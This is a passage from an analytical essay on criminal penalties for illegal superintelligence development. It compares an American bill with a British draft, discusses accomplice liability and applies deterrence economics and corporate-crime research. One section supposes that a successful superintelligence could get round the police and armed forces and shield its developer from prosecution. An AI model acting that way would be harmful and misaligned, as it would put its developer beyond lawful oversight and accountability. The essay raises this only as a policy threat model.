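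The doctrine seems well suited to a chief executive who avoids asking what the researchers are doing, but courts have mostly accepted convictions without a guilty mind where the penalties are light. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg producer after a salmonella outbreak, and even those were controversial. The American AI bill requires intent or recklessness and allows up to 20 years in prison, so a court would probably insist on proof of the executive's own mental state. Congress could add a minor offence of failing to supervise, with a sentence of months, to cover executives who can't be convicted of the main offence.

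### Clause 22 of the British draft

ControlAI's draft reaches further down an organisation than the American doctrine does. British statutes commonly make a director or manager guilty of a company's offence if they consented to it, connived at it or caused it through neglect. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is an example. Clause 22(1) instead covers two much larger groups:

- any individual "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence
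- any individual who takes part in activities that constitute the offence or contribute to it.

"Person" includes a company, so once the company has committed an offence, everyone who took part could be guilty of the same offence and face the same maximum sentence. The clause has no seniority requirement, and on a literal reading it could cover the electrician who wired the data centre.

Nor does clause 22(1) mention a mental state. That comes in only through the defence in clause 22(2), which an individual must establish by showing all of the following:

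- (a) they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offence or contribute to one
- (b) they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so
- (c) they took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

The conditions are joined by "and", so an employee who meets only two of them has no defence. Someone tricked into helping could meet (a) and (b) but fail (c) because they never asked what the work was for. It is also odd to expect people to take precautions against something they could not reasonably have known about. Courts would probably expect little of such a person, but the text does not require this.

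Condition (a) is ambiguous. If it refers to the work itself, the defence would be nearly worthless, because employees intend to do their work and so almost none could meet the condition. If it refers to the work's criminal character, an engineer who honestly believed the project was lawful could meet it. The second reading is more sensible, and a redraft should make it explicit.

As a result, a helper could be easier to convict than the main offender. Under clause 7 the prosecution must prove that the main offender acted intentionally or with reckless disregard. Under clause 22 it would need to prove only that the helper took part, and the helper would then have to show that they were not even careless. The ordinary English law of accessories requires the prosecution to prove much more. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's crime is evidence of an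 intention to assist it but does not replace that intention.

Judges might read "to show" in clause 22 as requiring a defendant only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the Law Lords thought this should be enough for a defendant who claimed ignorance and faced a possible life sentence for a drug offence. A junior employee deciding whether to accept a job could not rely on a court reading clause 22 this way.

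The draft leaves most of the distinctions between offenders to the judge at sentencing, who must weigh seniority under clause 17(4) along with control, precautions and cooperation. Senior authority covers directors, including people who act as directors without the title. It also covers anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the work, so a leading researcher with no formal rank could qualify. There is no minimum sentence, so a judge could imprison the chief executive for life and spare a technician prison, though the technician would still have been tried and convicted of helping to develop superintelligence.

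### Five people on one project

Suppose a company in London trains a model to break into computer networks unaided, because its leaders hope this will lead to superintelligence. The company rents its chips from a cloud provider.

The *chief executive* approved the goal and the budget, so the intentional offence in clause 7 would apply. A chief executive who had told the researchers to do whatever it took, and then avoided their reports, could still be guilty of recklessness under the British draft. An American prosecutor would probably need to show that the executive had read a warning. An executive working abroad could still be guilty of the British offence if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. Clause 38 extends to people who direct or materially influence such work, and courts could look at their decisions on funding, staff and computing.

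Most of the evidence against the *research lead* would come from the project's own documents. The lead chose the training method and read the test results, so would find it hard to claim ignorance under either bill. The lead's crime could also now more easily make the company criminally liable. Until recently, a British company was likely to escape liability if the head of a business line broke the general criminal law without the board's knowledge. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed this from 29 June, according to Lewis Silkin's *Corporate criminal liability financial services firms beware* (2026).

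The *junior engineer* maintains the software that feeds data to the chips, and a manager has described the model as a programming assistant. The engineer has taken part, so clause 22(1) applies. If the project's real goal was on a shared drive that the whole team could read, the engineer would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known about it. If the company kept the goal secret, the outcome might depend on whether the engineer had asked questions. In the United States the same engineer would probably not be convicted, because a prosecutor would have to prove intent, knowledge or conscious disregard of the risk.

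An *investor* is more exposed under the American bill, which explicitly prohibits funding. A venture capitalist who had seen the plan and paid for it could be a principal offender. The British draft does not list funding as an offence, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the investor was partly responsible or took part in activities that contributed to the crime. That argument is plausible against someone who voted for the project on the company's board, but weak against a pension fund that owns 1% of the shares.

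The *cloud provider's manager* has some protection until they become suspicious. Clause 12 requires designated providers to record a customer's purpose only so far as they know it, which on its own gives them a reason not to ask. But any provider that knows or suspects that a customer is using its chips for an offence must report it. Failing to report would bring only a civil penalty, but a manager who suspected the truth and kept renting out the chips could also be charged as a participant, and an email recording that suspicion would defeat the defence. The American bill does not specifically prohibit supplying chips, so prosecutors there would have to use the law on aiding and show that the manager knew what the customer was doing.

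### A law for bankers that nobody has used

Britain tried something similar with bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found a "strong case in principle" for holding bank leaders criminally responsible for some misconduct, according to 2 Hare Court's *Prosecuting bankers under the banking reform act 2013*. Parliament responded with section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, which allows up to seven years in prison and has been in force since 7 March 2016.

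Only a senior manager can commit the offence. The manager must have taken or agreed to a decision, or failed to take available steps to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must also have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and the decision must have caused the bank's failure. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, said the purpose was to make senior people "think twice" about risky conduct. The regulator had in mind cases like the failures of Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS.

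By September 2024 the Ministry of Justice had recorded no prosecutions for the offence, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Institutions* (2024). Greg Brandman, a partner at the law firm Eversheds, had told the New Law Journal that a successful prosecution was very unlikely because of the many evidential hurdles. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure* (2016) called the offence an unworkable paper tiger on the day it came into force.

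The absence of prosecutions under section 36 does not show whether the law has worked. Few British banks have failed since 2016, and the best-known case, Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in 2023, followed the collapse of its American parent. Section 36 may have made bankers more careful, or it may have had no effect while stricter capital rules kept banks solvent.

ControlAI's draft would be easier to use than section 36 because it avoids the hardest problems of proof. A prosecutor would not have to show that a catastrophe had happened or trace it back to a particular decision, and recklessness under clause 8 does not require awareness of the risk.

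The Senior Managers Regime, introduced alongside the criminal offence in the banking reforms, may be a more useful model than the offence itself. It made banks specify which senior manager was responsible for what. Brandman dismissed the criminal offence but welcomed this clarity. An AI law could require every large laboratory to name the person responsible for each training run before it begins. A court would then find it much easier to decide whose job it was to prevent a violation. But such duties can weaken once a crisis has passed. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) described changes to the banking regime as part of an effort to halve its burden on firms.

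### Leaders or researchers

In a company that openly defies the limits, leaders are the natural people to charge. They know the whole plan, they have the authority to stop it, and prosecutors can easily identify them. They are also responsible for the bonuses and threats that may keep reluctant staff at work. But convicting a leader may not end the project, since a company can appoint another chief executive within a day.

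Researchers with the right skills are harder to replace. Suppose a project depends on 20 specialists, and the threat of prison gives each of them a 10% chance of leaving. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is about 88%. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it would help enforcement, though only if losing one specialist would stop the work. A rogue project would also try to recruit people already committed to it, who would be less likely to leave than the average researcher. A project run mostly by AI agents might need only a few people.

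A more basic difficulty is that each person may know only part of what the organisation is doing. Krook describes the "many hands" problem, in which an organisation causes harm but no single person is clearly responsible. A leader can create this problem deliberately by dividing the work so that each researcher sees only a harmless piece. The threat of prison cannot deter those researchers, because they do not know they are breaking the law, and punishing them afterwards would be unfair and useless. Dividing the work would probably also slow progress, because the researchers could not discuss the whole project.

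I would therefore expect a law to work better if it asked more of leaders than of their staff.

Leaders could be liable for recklessness or for failing to supervise, and researchers only if they knew what the project was for. ControlAI's draft does nearly the opposite, because clause 22 lets a court convict a helper on less proof of guilt than it needs to convict the person in charge. The distinction between leaders and researchers disappears in a small independent group, where the same three people may lead the project, pay for it and write the code. All of them would know what the project was for, so the prosecution's main difficulty would be finding them.

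## How the threat of prison enters a developer's decision

A law can apply to the right people and still fail if the prospect of prison doesn't change their decisions. Economists who study the choice to offend still start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 article. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders may have the same motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

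### The basic calculation

In its simplest form, the model predicts that the threat of punishment deters an offence when

p × S > G

Here p is the chance of punishment, S is how bad the punishment would be for the offender, and G is what the offender gains from the crime. The product p × S is the expected sanction. The values of p, S and G are the developer's own estimates, so a surveillance system that would certainly catch a project does not raise p if the developer has never heard of it.

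Becker counted psychological as well as financial income in the gain, G. For an AI developer, G could include a stake in a very valuable company, fame for getting there first and power over rivals or governments. It could also include the belief that the project will save lives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, trained as a biologist and hoped to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls joining the AI field in 2014 because it looked like the best way to speed up that work. Amodei wants legal limits on AI, but a less patient person with the same hope might believe that every month of delay causes deaths.

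G includes only the gain over the best lawful alternative. A researcher who could earn nearly as much at a laboratory that obeys the limit has a small G, even if the salary is high.

The severity S also varies from person to person. Becker counted both lost earnings and the value a person places on lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence is more severe for someone who would earn more outside. *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2018) provides some evidence for this from bank robbers, who must decide whether to stay another minute and collect more money at a greater risk of arrest. The paper used those choices to estimate how much each robber dreaded prison, and found that the more able robbers dreaded it more. Bank robbers are very different from machine-learning researchers, but skilled people in both groups have more to lose.

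The chance p depends on whether anyone discovers the project, and then on whether prosecutors can arrest and convict the people behind it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a founder would be willing to serve ten years in prison in exchange for success, so G is 10 prison-years. The maximum sentence is 20 years, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, and the founder expects to receive all of it if punished. The threat deters the founder only if p, the founder's estimate of the chance of punishment, exceeds 0.5. If p is 0.05, the sentence would have to be longer than 200 years to deter the founder.

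Lawmakers may still prefer to lengthen the sentence, because detection costs money. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) gives the example of a four-year sentence with a 30% chance of punishment. A five-year sentence with a 24% chance produces the same expected term, 1.2 years, and needs less policing. Becker thought this saving helped explain why governments have often combined harsh penalties with weak enforcement. Lawmakers can keep making this trade only until the sentence reaches the length of a human life.

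### When success offers an escape

The police may be unable to arrest a developer who builds superintelligence, whereas they can still arrest a bank robber who gets away with the money. By the British draft's definition, a superintelligence could get round the police and the armed forces, so if it obeyed its developer, it could presumably keep the developer out of court.

Let q be the developer's estimate of the chance that success would put them beyond punishment. If punishment comes only after success, the threat deters when

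p × (1 − q) × S > G

where p now means the chance of punishment if the state can still punish. With q at 0.4, the founder's 20 years shrink to 12, and p must exceed 10/12, or about 0.83. With q at 0.5 or more, no chance of punishment is high enough.

A founder might expect to escape punishment even without a machine that fights the police. The government might drop the charges in return for the model, or pardon the founder for curing a disease. Such a belief can affect the decision even if it is wrong. A developer who doubts that the system would obey anyone should have a low q, but also has less reason to build it. The people most drawn to a rogue project are therefore likely to be those most confident that they would escape punishment.

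### How long a 20-year sentence feels

People generally give less weight to costs that lie further in the future. Suppose the founder discounts the future at 10% a year, so that a prison year counts for 1/1.1 as much if it ends one year from now, 1/1.1² as much if it ends two years from now, and so on. A 20-year sentence is then worth

(1 − 1.1^−20) / 0.1 ≈ 8.5

prison-years. That is less than the founder's G of 10, so even certain punishment fails to deter, provided the founder still gets the gain. Polinsky and Shavell count the first year in full, which raises the total to about 9.4 but doesn't change the outcome. A trial that delayed prison by three years would reduce the 8.5 to about 6.4.

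Longer sentences add little deterrence. At the same discount rate, doubling the term from 20 years to 40 raises its present value by only about 15%, and a sentence that never ended would have a present value of exactly 10 years. A developer this impatient would see little difference between the American bill's 20 years and the British draft's life sentence.

Ordinary offenders seem to be even less patient. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, studied a mass pardon in Italy that left former prisoners facing sentences of different lengths if they reoffended. They estimated from reoffending rates that offenders give a year in prison only 74% as much weight when it is a year further away. At that rate, a 20-year sentence carries the weight of 2.8 undiscounted years, and the first five years account for almost four-fifths of that. *Crime, Punishment, and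 Myopia* compares American offenders just before and just after they turn 18, when they start to face longer adult sentences, and reports very little change in their behaviour.

A founder may well be more patient. Mastrobuoni and Rivers found that discounting varied with age, education and type of crime, and someone who has spent ten years building a company has shown some patience. At a discount rate of 3%, the 20 years are worth 14.9, so the threat of prison would deter the founder again if p exceeded 0.67. Above a rate of about 7.8%, even certain punishment would not deter the founder in this example. If the rewards are also years away, discounting shrinks G as well. But a developer who expects AI to transform the world within five years may not think much about the fifteenth year of a sentence, however patient they are about other things.

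Much of the harm of a prison sentence may also come at the start. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that humiliation and brutality may come early, and that the stigma comes mainly from having been in prison at all. In one of their examples, the offender suffers 200 units of harm in the first year and 10 in each later year. A two-year term then causes 210 units of harm and a 20-year term 390, so a sentence ten times as long causes less than twice the harm. This pattern seems plausible for a well-known executive, who could lose the company and the career on the day of conviction.

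Under either assumption, a given percentage increase in p deters more than the same percentage increase in the length of the sentence. Field studies of crime have found roughly the same. Becker showed that people who like risk also respond more to the chance of punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to its severity. Founders of speculative companies are probably more likely than most people to like risk.

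### Arrest before the work is finished

In the calculation so far, the offender keeps the gain. If police interrupt a training run, the developer goes to prison without it. The value of q also stops mattering, because an unfinished system cannot protect anyone.

In the least favourable case for enforcement, a developer who finishes the work is never punished. The developer then weighs a chance p of serving S without gaining G against a chance 1 − p of gaining G without punishment. The threat deters when p × S > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently when p > G/(G + S). For the founder with a G of 10 and an undiscounted S of 20, p must exceed one in three.

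The table shows how likely punishment must be to deter someone under each set of assumptions. The engineer in the last row would get a good bonus and interesting work from the project, which together matter as much to the engineer as avoiding one year in prison.

| Developer | Discount rate | q | If punishment comes only after success | If arrest comes only before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, G = 10 | None | 0 | Above 50% | Above 33% |
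| Founder, G = 10 | None | 0.4 | Above 83% | Above 33% |
| Founder, G = 10 | 3% | 0.4 | Certainty is not enough | Above 40% |
| Founder, G = 10 | 10% | 0 | Certainty is not enough | Above 54% |
| Engineer, G = 1 | 10% | 0.4 | Above 20% | Above 11% |

The prospect of early arrest would deter the impatient founder only if the founder believed the authorities were more likely than not to find the hidden project in time. That is still a demanding condition, but it could be met, whereas punishment afterwards would not deter this founder even if it were certain.

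### Having no reason to stop

A developer who has already broken the law must decide every day whether to continue. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, a reprint of a 1970 article) explains why very heavy penalties can weaken the reason to stop. If a thief would lose a hand for stealing $5, he might as well take $5,000. If attackers face execution for minor assault as well as murder, they have no reason to stop short of killing. The extra discouragement that the law attaches to each further step is called marginal deterrence.

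The American bill sets a single maximum sentence of 20 years, so a founder who has just passed the pause's compute threshold could receive the same sentence as one who completes a superintelligence.

Suppose this founder has an undiscounted S of 20 years, a p of 0.5 and a q of 0.4. Quitting now leaves an expected sanction of 10 years for what the founder has already done. Finishing brings the gain and reduces the expected sanction to 6 years, because success might provide an escape. Unless quitting lowers the sentence or the chance of a conviction, the law gives the founder a reason to hurry.

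In practice, judges do not give everyone the maximum sentence, and the British draft's sentencing rules would favour someone who stopped. Stigler also expected governments to pursue serious crimes harder, so the chance of punishment may rise as the project becomes more dangerous, even if the sentence can't. But a founder deciding whether to shut down the machines would be relying on a judge to be lenient later.

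A law could instead reserve its longest sentences for the last steps. If breaking the pause carried five years and building superintelligence 20, the founder's expected sanction would be 2.5 years for quitting and 6 for finishing. The 3.5-year difference is too small to outweigh a gain worth 10 years, but it is enough to deter the engineer whose gain is worth only one. Promising leniency to people who stop and report the project would widen the difference.

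Lighter penalties for early steps also make it more tempting to begin. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models this trade-off. The authorities in the model monitor every level of an activity at the same rate but can vary how often they prosecute and how severely they punish. The best policy lets expected penalties for the less harmful acts rise more slowly than the harm does, and leaves some very minor acts legal. For AI, this would mean tolerating some small experiments that the British draft would make punishable by life imprisonment. How far to go depends on whether those experiments are really minor. If one of them could lead to superintelligence within weeks, authorities who are lenient about it may have no time to punish the next step.

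### Developers who accept a risk of extinction

Some people doubt that prison could deter anyone who is already willing to risk human extinction. A developer who builds AI while thinking it might kill everyone has accepted a chance of their own death, and a prison term looks minor by comparison. The accusation that laboratories take this risk also comes from within the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

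A developer could consistently accept a risk of extinction and still be deterred by prison. A developer with 40 years left to live who puts the chance of extinction at 10% faces an expected loss of four years of life. A 50% chance of a 20-year sentence means an expected ten years in prison. If a year in prison is more than 40% as bad as a year of life lost, prison is the larger personal threat. At a 50% chance of extinction, the expected loss would be 20 years of life, and this argument would be much weaker.

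The comparison also assumes that the developer could avoid the risk of extinction by quitting, which many developers don't believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who supports an international ban, writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that AI researchers tell themselves others would take their place, and he agrees with them. For a developer who believes this, quitting brings almost no safety, so their decision to continue is little evidence of how much they fear death. Quitting would, however, remove most of their risk of prison.

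Prison is also easier to imagine than extinction, which has no precedent and would happen to everyone at once. A developer can picture being arrested, perhaps in front of their children, and having the photograph printed in newspapers. Yudkowsky thinks the founders of AI companies "have been selected to be blind to difficulties". If so, some of them have never meaningfully accepted a serious risk of extinction, because it doesn't feel real to them. The threat of prison might affect them even though the threat of extinction does not. But the same optimism could convince them that the police will never find out.

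The threat of prison is weakest against a developer who believes the project will save humanity. Someone who thinks it would raise our chance of survival by one percentage point may feel responsible for 80 million lives and see 20 years in prison as minor by comparison. Many people with grand beliefs still look after themselves, so probably few would ignore the threat. A longer sentence would not deter those few, so stopping them requires taking away their chips or arresting them.

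Even a fanatical founder usually needs help from people who are not fanatics. Most engineers could do similar work lawfully, and a modest chance of prison may be enough to make them choose the lawful work. Yudkowsky's point that a researcher who quits will be replaced applies to a lawful race, where others want the well-paid job. Under a criminal ban, the replacement would face prison too.

### Reassuring developers who would rather comply

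In Becker's model, each offender decides alone, but a laboratory must also consider what its rivals will do. A penalty can change what the laboratory expects of them even if it does not fear the penalty itself.

Suppose two laboratories each get a payoff of 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. A laboratory that races alone gets 3, and one that pauses alone gets 0. Both would prefer a common pause, but pausing alone is the worst outcome. If r is the chance that the other laboratory will pause, pausing is worth 4r on average and racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), or 2 + r, so a laboratory should pause only if r is above two-thirds. A law that makes a rival's violation unlikely can raise r above two-thirds, even if neither laboratory fears prison for itself.

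Pausing is harder for a laboratory with more rivals. If one racing rival is enough to spoil the pause, and the rivals decide independently, a laboratory with four rivals would need to be about 90% sure that each one will pause.

In September 2026 the leading developers said they wanted to slow down together. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were among those who agreed. In his essay, Amodei blamed commercial incentives for encouraging a race to the bottom, and Karpf quotes the passage with approval in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public.

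The endorsements are weak evidence of how the companies would behave without a law. If racing alone yielded 5 instead of 3 in the example, each laboratory would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. Both would still endorse a rule that bound everyone, because a common pause yields 4 and a common race only 2. A company that secretly hoped to cheat could make the same public statement. In this version, reassurance about the other laboratory's plans would not stop either from racing, so the penalty would have to reduce the reward for racing.

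By December, agreement in principle had also not led to agreement on a law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's later request for rules covering all frontier companies was received coldly outside Anthropic. People can support a slower pace without supporting prison terms, although a rival's promise is more believable when its leaders could go to prison for breaking it.

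The law can reassure companies only if they can see that it also binds their competitors. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and a penalty that served mainly to reassure would rarely lead to a trial. A secret investigation might catch a violator, but it would not reassure a company that was deciding whether to pause.

As reassurance leads more developers to obey the limit, a developer gains more by breaking it. In the first version of the example, a laboratory that races gets 2 if the other also races and 3 if the other holds back. A successful limit therefore raises G for the last developer tempted to break it, and the law has to threaten that developer with more than would have been enough during an open race.

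### Making the work disreputable

Criminal law also marks conduct as shameful in the eyes of society, and some people obey for that reason without estimating their chance of arrest. Becker allowed for this in a general way, since anything that makes people more law-abiding reduces crime even if p and S stay the same. Coxon left a lawful and well-paid field on moral grounds. More researchers would presumably leave, or never join, if the work were a crime.

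A ban would remove much of what attracts developers. Yudkowsky describes researchers as looking for pieces of a puzzle in return for fame and fortune. A researcher who broke the ban couldn't present the results at a conference or put the project on a CV, and the company couldn't sell its product openly or list its shares. These losses would reduce G before any court was involved.

The threat of prison also makes recruitment dangerous. Suppose a secret project needs ten specialists and only 200 people in the world have the right skills. If 95% of them would refuse to do criminal work, exactly ten are left, and the founder doesn't know which ten. Anyone who refuses could report the founder to the police.

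Stigma works only if most of the profession accepts the law. If most researchers thought the limit was foolish, a conviction might earn their admiration, as arrests sometimes do for protesters. Stigma also drives away the people with doubts first. Those who stay are likely to be more committed to the project and to each other, so the smaller team may be harder to frighten and less likely to contain an informer.

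## What research on executives and professionals shows about deterrence

In the economic model, developers respond to both the chance of punishment and its severity. Studies of actual offenders find that the chance has a much stronger effect. Daniel Nagin, an American criminologist, reviewed these studies in 2013. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research institute, summarized his review in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim to the certainty of apprehension, regardless of the consequences that follow.

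The narrower claim matters because the chance of punishment has several parts. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being caught and, once caught, a 50% chance of being convicted. The overall chance of punishment is then 10%. A government could double that by catching twice as many offenders or by convicting everyone it catches. The economic model treats the two as equally effective deterrents, but the evidence Nagin relies on supports a deterrent effect only from catching more offenders.

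Harsher sentences do deter some crime. Under California's three-strikes law of 1994, a person with two convictions for serious or violent crimes faced 25 years to life for a third felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared such people with others who had been tried for two such crimes but whose second conviction was for a lesser offense. The threat of the longer sentence reduced felony arrests in the first group by 17 to 20%, a modest effect for one of the harshest sentencing laws in the United States.

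Most of this research concerns burglars, car thieves, drug dealers and drunk drivers. Much of the evidence on certainty comes from putting more police officers on the street, which would not help detect an illegal training run. *How to Punish a Corporation*, an article on New York University's compliance blog, cautions against assuming that findings on street and violent crime also apply to corporate misconduct.

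### Pooled results for managers and companies

The broadest evidence on corporate crime comes from *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes such reviews on social policy. The team searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies. Many lacked the figures needed for a comparison. The team combined the rest by meta-analysis, which averages the studies' results and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

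The largest group of results on punitive sanctions against individuals was 11 correlations between sanctions and offending. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a positive one, up to a maximum of 1, means here that stronger sanctions went with less crime. The average was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.14. Six other results, which compared two groups of people, also averaged close to zero.

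The data are therefore consistent with either no effect or a modest one. As a rough illustration, suppose half of all managers would commit some offence. A correlation of 0.14, the top of the range, would mean that about 43% of those facing the stronger threat offended, compared with 57% of those facing the weaker one. That reduction would be worthwhile for ordinary corporate crime, but it is far smaller than the twentyfold reduction needed in the earlier example of 20 laboratories.

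None of these averages isolates the effect of prison. The review grouped guilty verdicts, prosecutions, fines and jail sentences as punitive sanctions, and the offences ranged from pollution to financial fraud. Some studies measured recorded violations, while others measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation. Across all the types of intervention, 16 of the 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Older studies mostly found stronger effects, and non-experimental studies found stronger effects than experimental ones in both categories where the review could compare them. Some of the apparent deterrence may therefore come from weak research methods.

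*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Among single approaches, only regulatory policies such as inspections had a significant effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. Combining approaches consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The paper recommends regular inspections, accompanied by education or cooperation with the industry, and a mixture of other measures.

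It is unclear why combinations did better. They may catch offenders whom a single measure would miss, or the studies of them may differ in other ways. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) shows, with data from the same project, that averaging is problematic when a field is so loosely defined. "Corporate crime" can include both an unsafe ladder and a worldwide price-fixing scheme, and there is no reason to expect the same threat to deter both equally.

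### Nursing homes that expected to get caught

Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) tested the economic model on people who ran Australian nursing homes. The federal government had introduced 31 standards of care in 1987, after scandals about neglected residents. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes soon after inspectors had visited. The homes had about 40 employees on average and little or no middle management, so the chief executive could usually make the staff comply.

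Each executive estimated the chance that the authorities would notice if the home kept failing six standards, and the chance of each of five penalties if it did not improve. The penalties ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. The executives also rated how bad each penalty would be compared with a freeze on funding for new residents. For each penalty, Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied together the chance of detection, the chance of the penalty and its severity, then added the results. The total is essentially the expected sanction from the economic model.

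It had almost no correlation with compliance: −0.01 on the inspectors' ratings and 0.02 on the executives' own. The perceived chance that state inspectors would notice violations had a correlation of about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in compliance between homes. That effect disappeared when the researchers included all the penalties in one analysis. The perceived chance of detection by federal inspectors, who had taken over most of the work, made no difference.

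Braithwaite and Makkai looked for groups in which the model might hold. They analyzed owners, profit-making homes, unemotional executives and executives who said they had thought about the legal consequences separately, but the threats worked no better in any of these groups. Replacing the $2,000 fine with a prison sentence for the home's owner made no difference either. However, no court had ever imposed a prison sentence for poor care, and the executive was often not the owner, so this result is weak evidence about executives who might go to prison themselves.

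The results may also understate deterrence in the industry as a whole. On average, the executives put the chance of federal detection at 76%, which the researchers thought unrealistically high, and the homes met most of the standards. If nearly everyone expects to be caught and mostly complies, small differences in the perceived chance of detection cannot explain much about compliance. A follow-up study, *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), used data collected over time and again found partial support for the idea that executives who think detection is likely run more compliant homes.

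### Insider trading after the first prosecution

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public doesn't have. Many countries banned it years before they prosecuted anyone, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare the effects of passing a law with the effects of enforcing it. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever enforced the ban.

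Bhattacharya and Daouk measured the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a country's shares. Investors demand a higher return when they expect insiders to cheat them. After accounting for several other influences, the researchers found that the cost of equity did not change when a country passed its insider trading law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

This evidence is indirect. A fall in the cost of equity shows that investors were less worried, but not that fewer insiders were trading. A government that starts to prosecute insiders may also be reforming its markets in other ways. Written rules may still matter, since *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* links stricter laws with more accurate share prices and more active trading. Even so, a single prosecution seems to have reassured investors in a way that the statute alone had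 not.

An unenforced law may do harm. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) reports that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed an insider-trading law and did not enforce it. One plausible explanation is that honest insiders stop trading, which leaves larger profits for the dishonest ones. A laboratory that broke an AI limit would similarly gain when its rivals obeyed it.

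*Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Pagnotta, 2023) studied insiders themselves, using records from 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When expected penalties rose, insiders traded earlier and less aggressively, and concentrated on more valuable tips. The study covered only people who still traded, so it cannot count those who were deterred altogether. But it shows that professionals who break the law may still take penalties into account. It would be worrying if AI developers also concentrated on the most valuable opportunities, since the most valuable illegal project may also be the most dangerous.

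### Prison and the fear of it in cartels

The best evidence that the threat of prison deters business people comes from research on cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. In 2007 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, published a survey of 234 competition lawyers and 202 companies by the consultancy Deloitte. Both groups ranked criminal penalties as the most important reason to obey competition law. The companies ranked the disqualification of directors second, ahead of bad publicity and fines, while the lawyers ranked fines second.

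The two penalties that the companies ranked highest both fall on individuals, and an employer can't bear either one for them. The ranking supports individual criminal liability in general, but not any particular length of sentence. The maximum sentence for the British cartel offence was five years, a quarter of the maximum in the American AI bill.

The rankings also show that people can fear a penalty their own courts have never imposed. Britain made cartels a crime in 2003, but the first convictions came in 2008, after the survey. The respondents may have been thinking of the United States, where courts had for decades been sending executives to prison for price-fixing and had begun to imprison foreigners too.

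But the ranking reflects opinions about motives. Competition lawyers regularly warn clients about penalties, and a company that agrees to answer questions about compliance is probably not running a cartel. The survey also asked how many cartels other companies had abandoned or changed because of each of the authority's decisions. The lawyers' answers implied about five per decision and the companies' about 16, which suggests that neither group really knew.

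### People who would not do it anyway

Some managers obey the law without considering the penalty, because they think the offence is wrong. Paternoster and Simpson (1996), in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, gave business students and executives short, randomly varied stories about a manager who fixed prices, paid a bribe, falsified sales figures or broke pollution rules. After each story, the respondents rated how likely they were to do the same, how likely and how severe punishment would be, and how immoral the act was.

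People who strongly disapproved of the act had already ruled it out, so what they expected to gain or lose made almost no difference. Among people with weaker objections, who seemed most in need of deterrence, the threat of punishment reduced the stated likelihood of offending.

The nursing-home study, however, found that the threat of sanctions worked no better on executives with a weaker belief in the law. Differences between the two studies might explain the different results. The nursing-home study measured real compliance with standards that a home could fail through poor organisation, while the other study asked about imagined crimes, most of them deliberate. People answering a questionnaire about punishment may also think about it more than they would at work.

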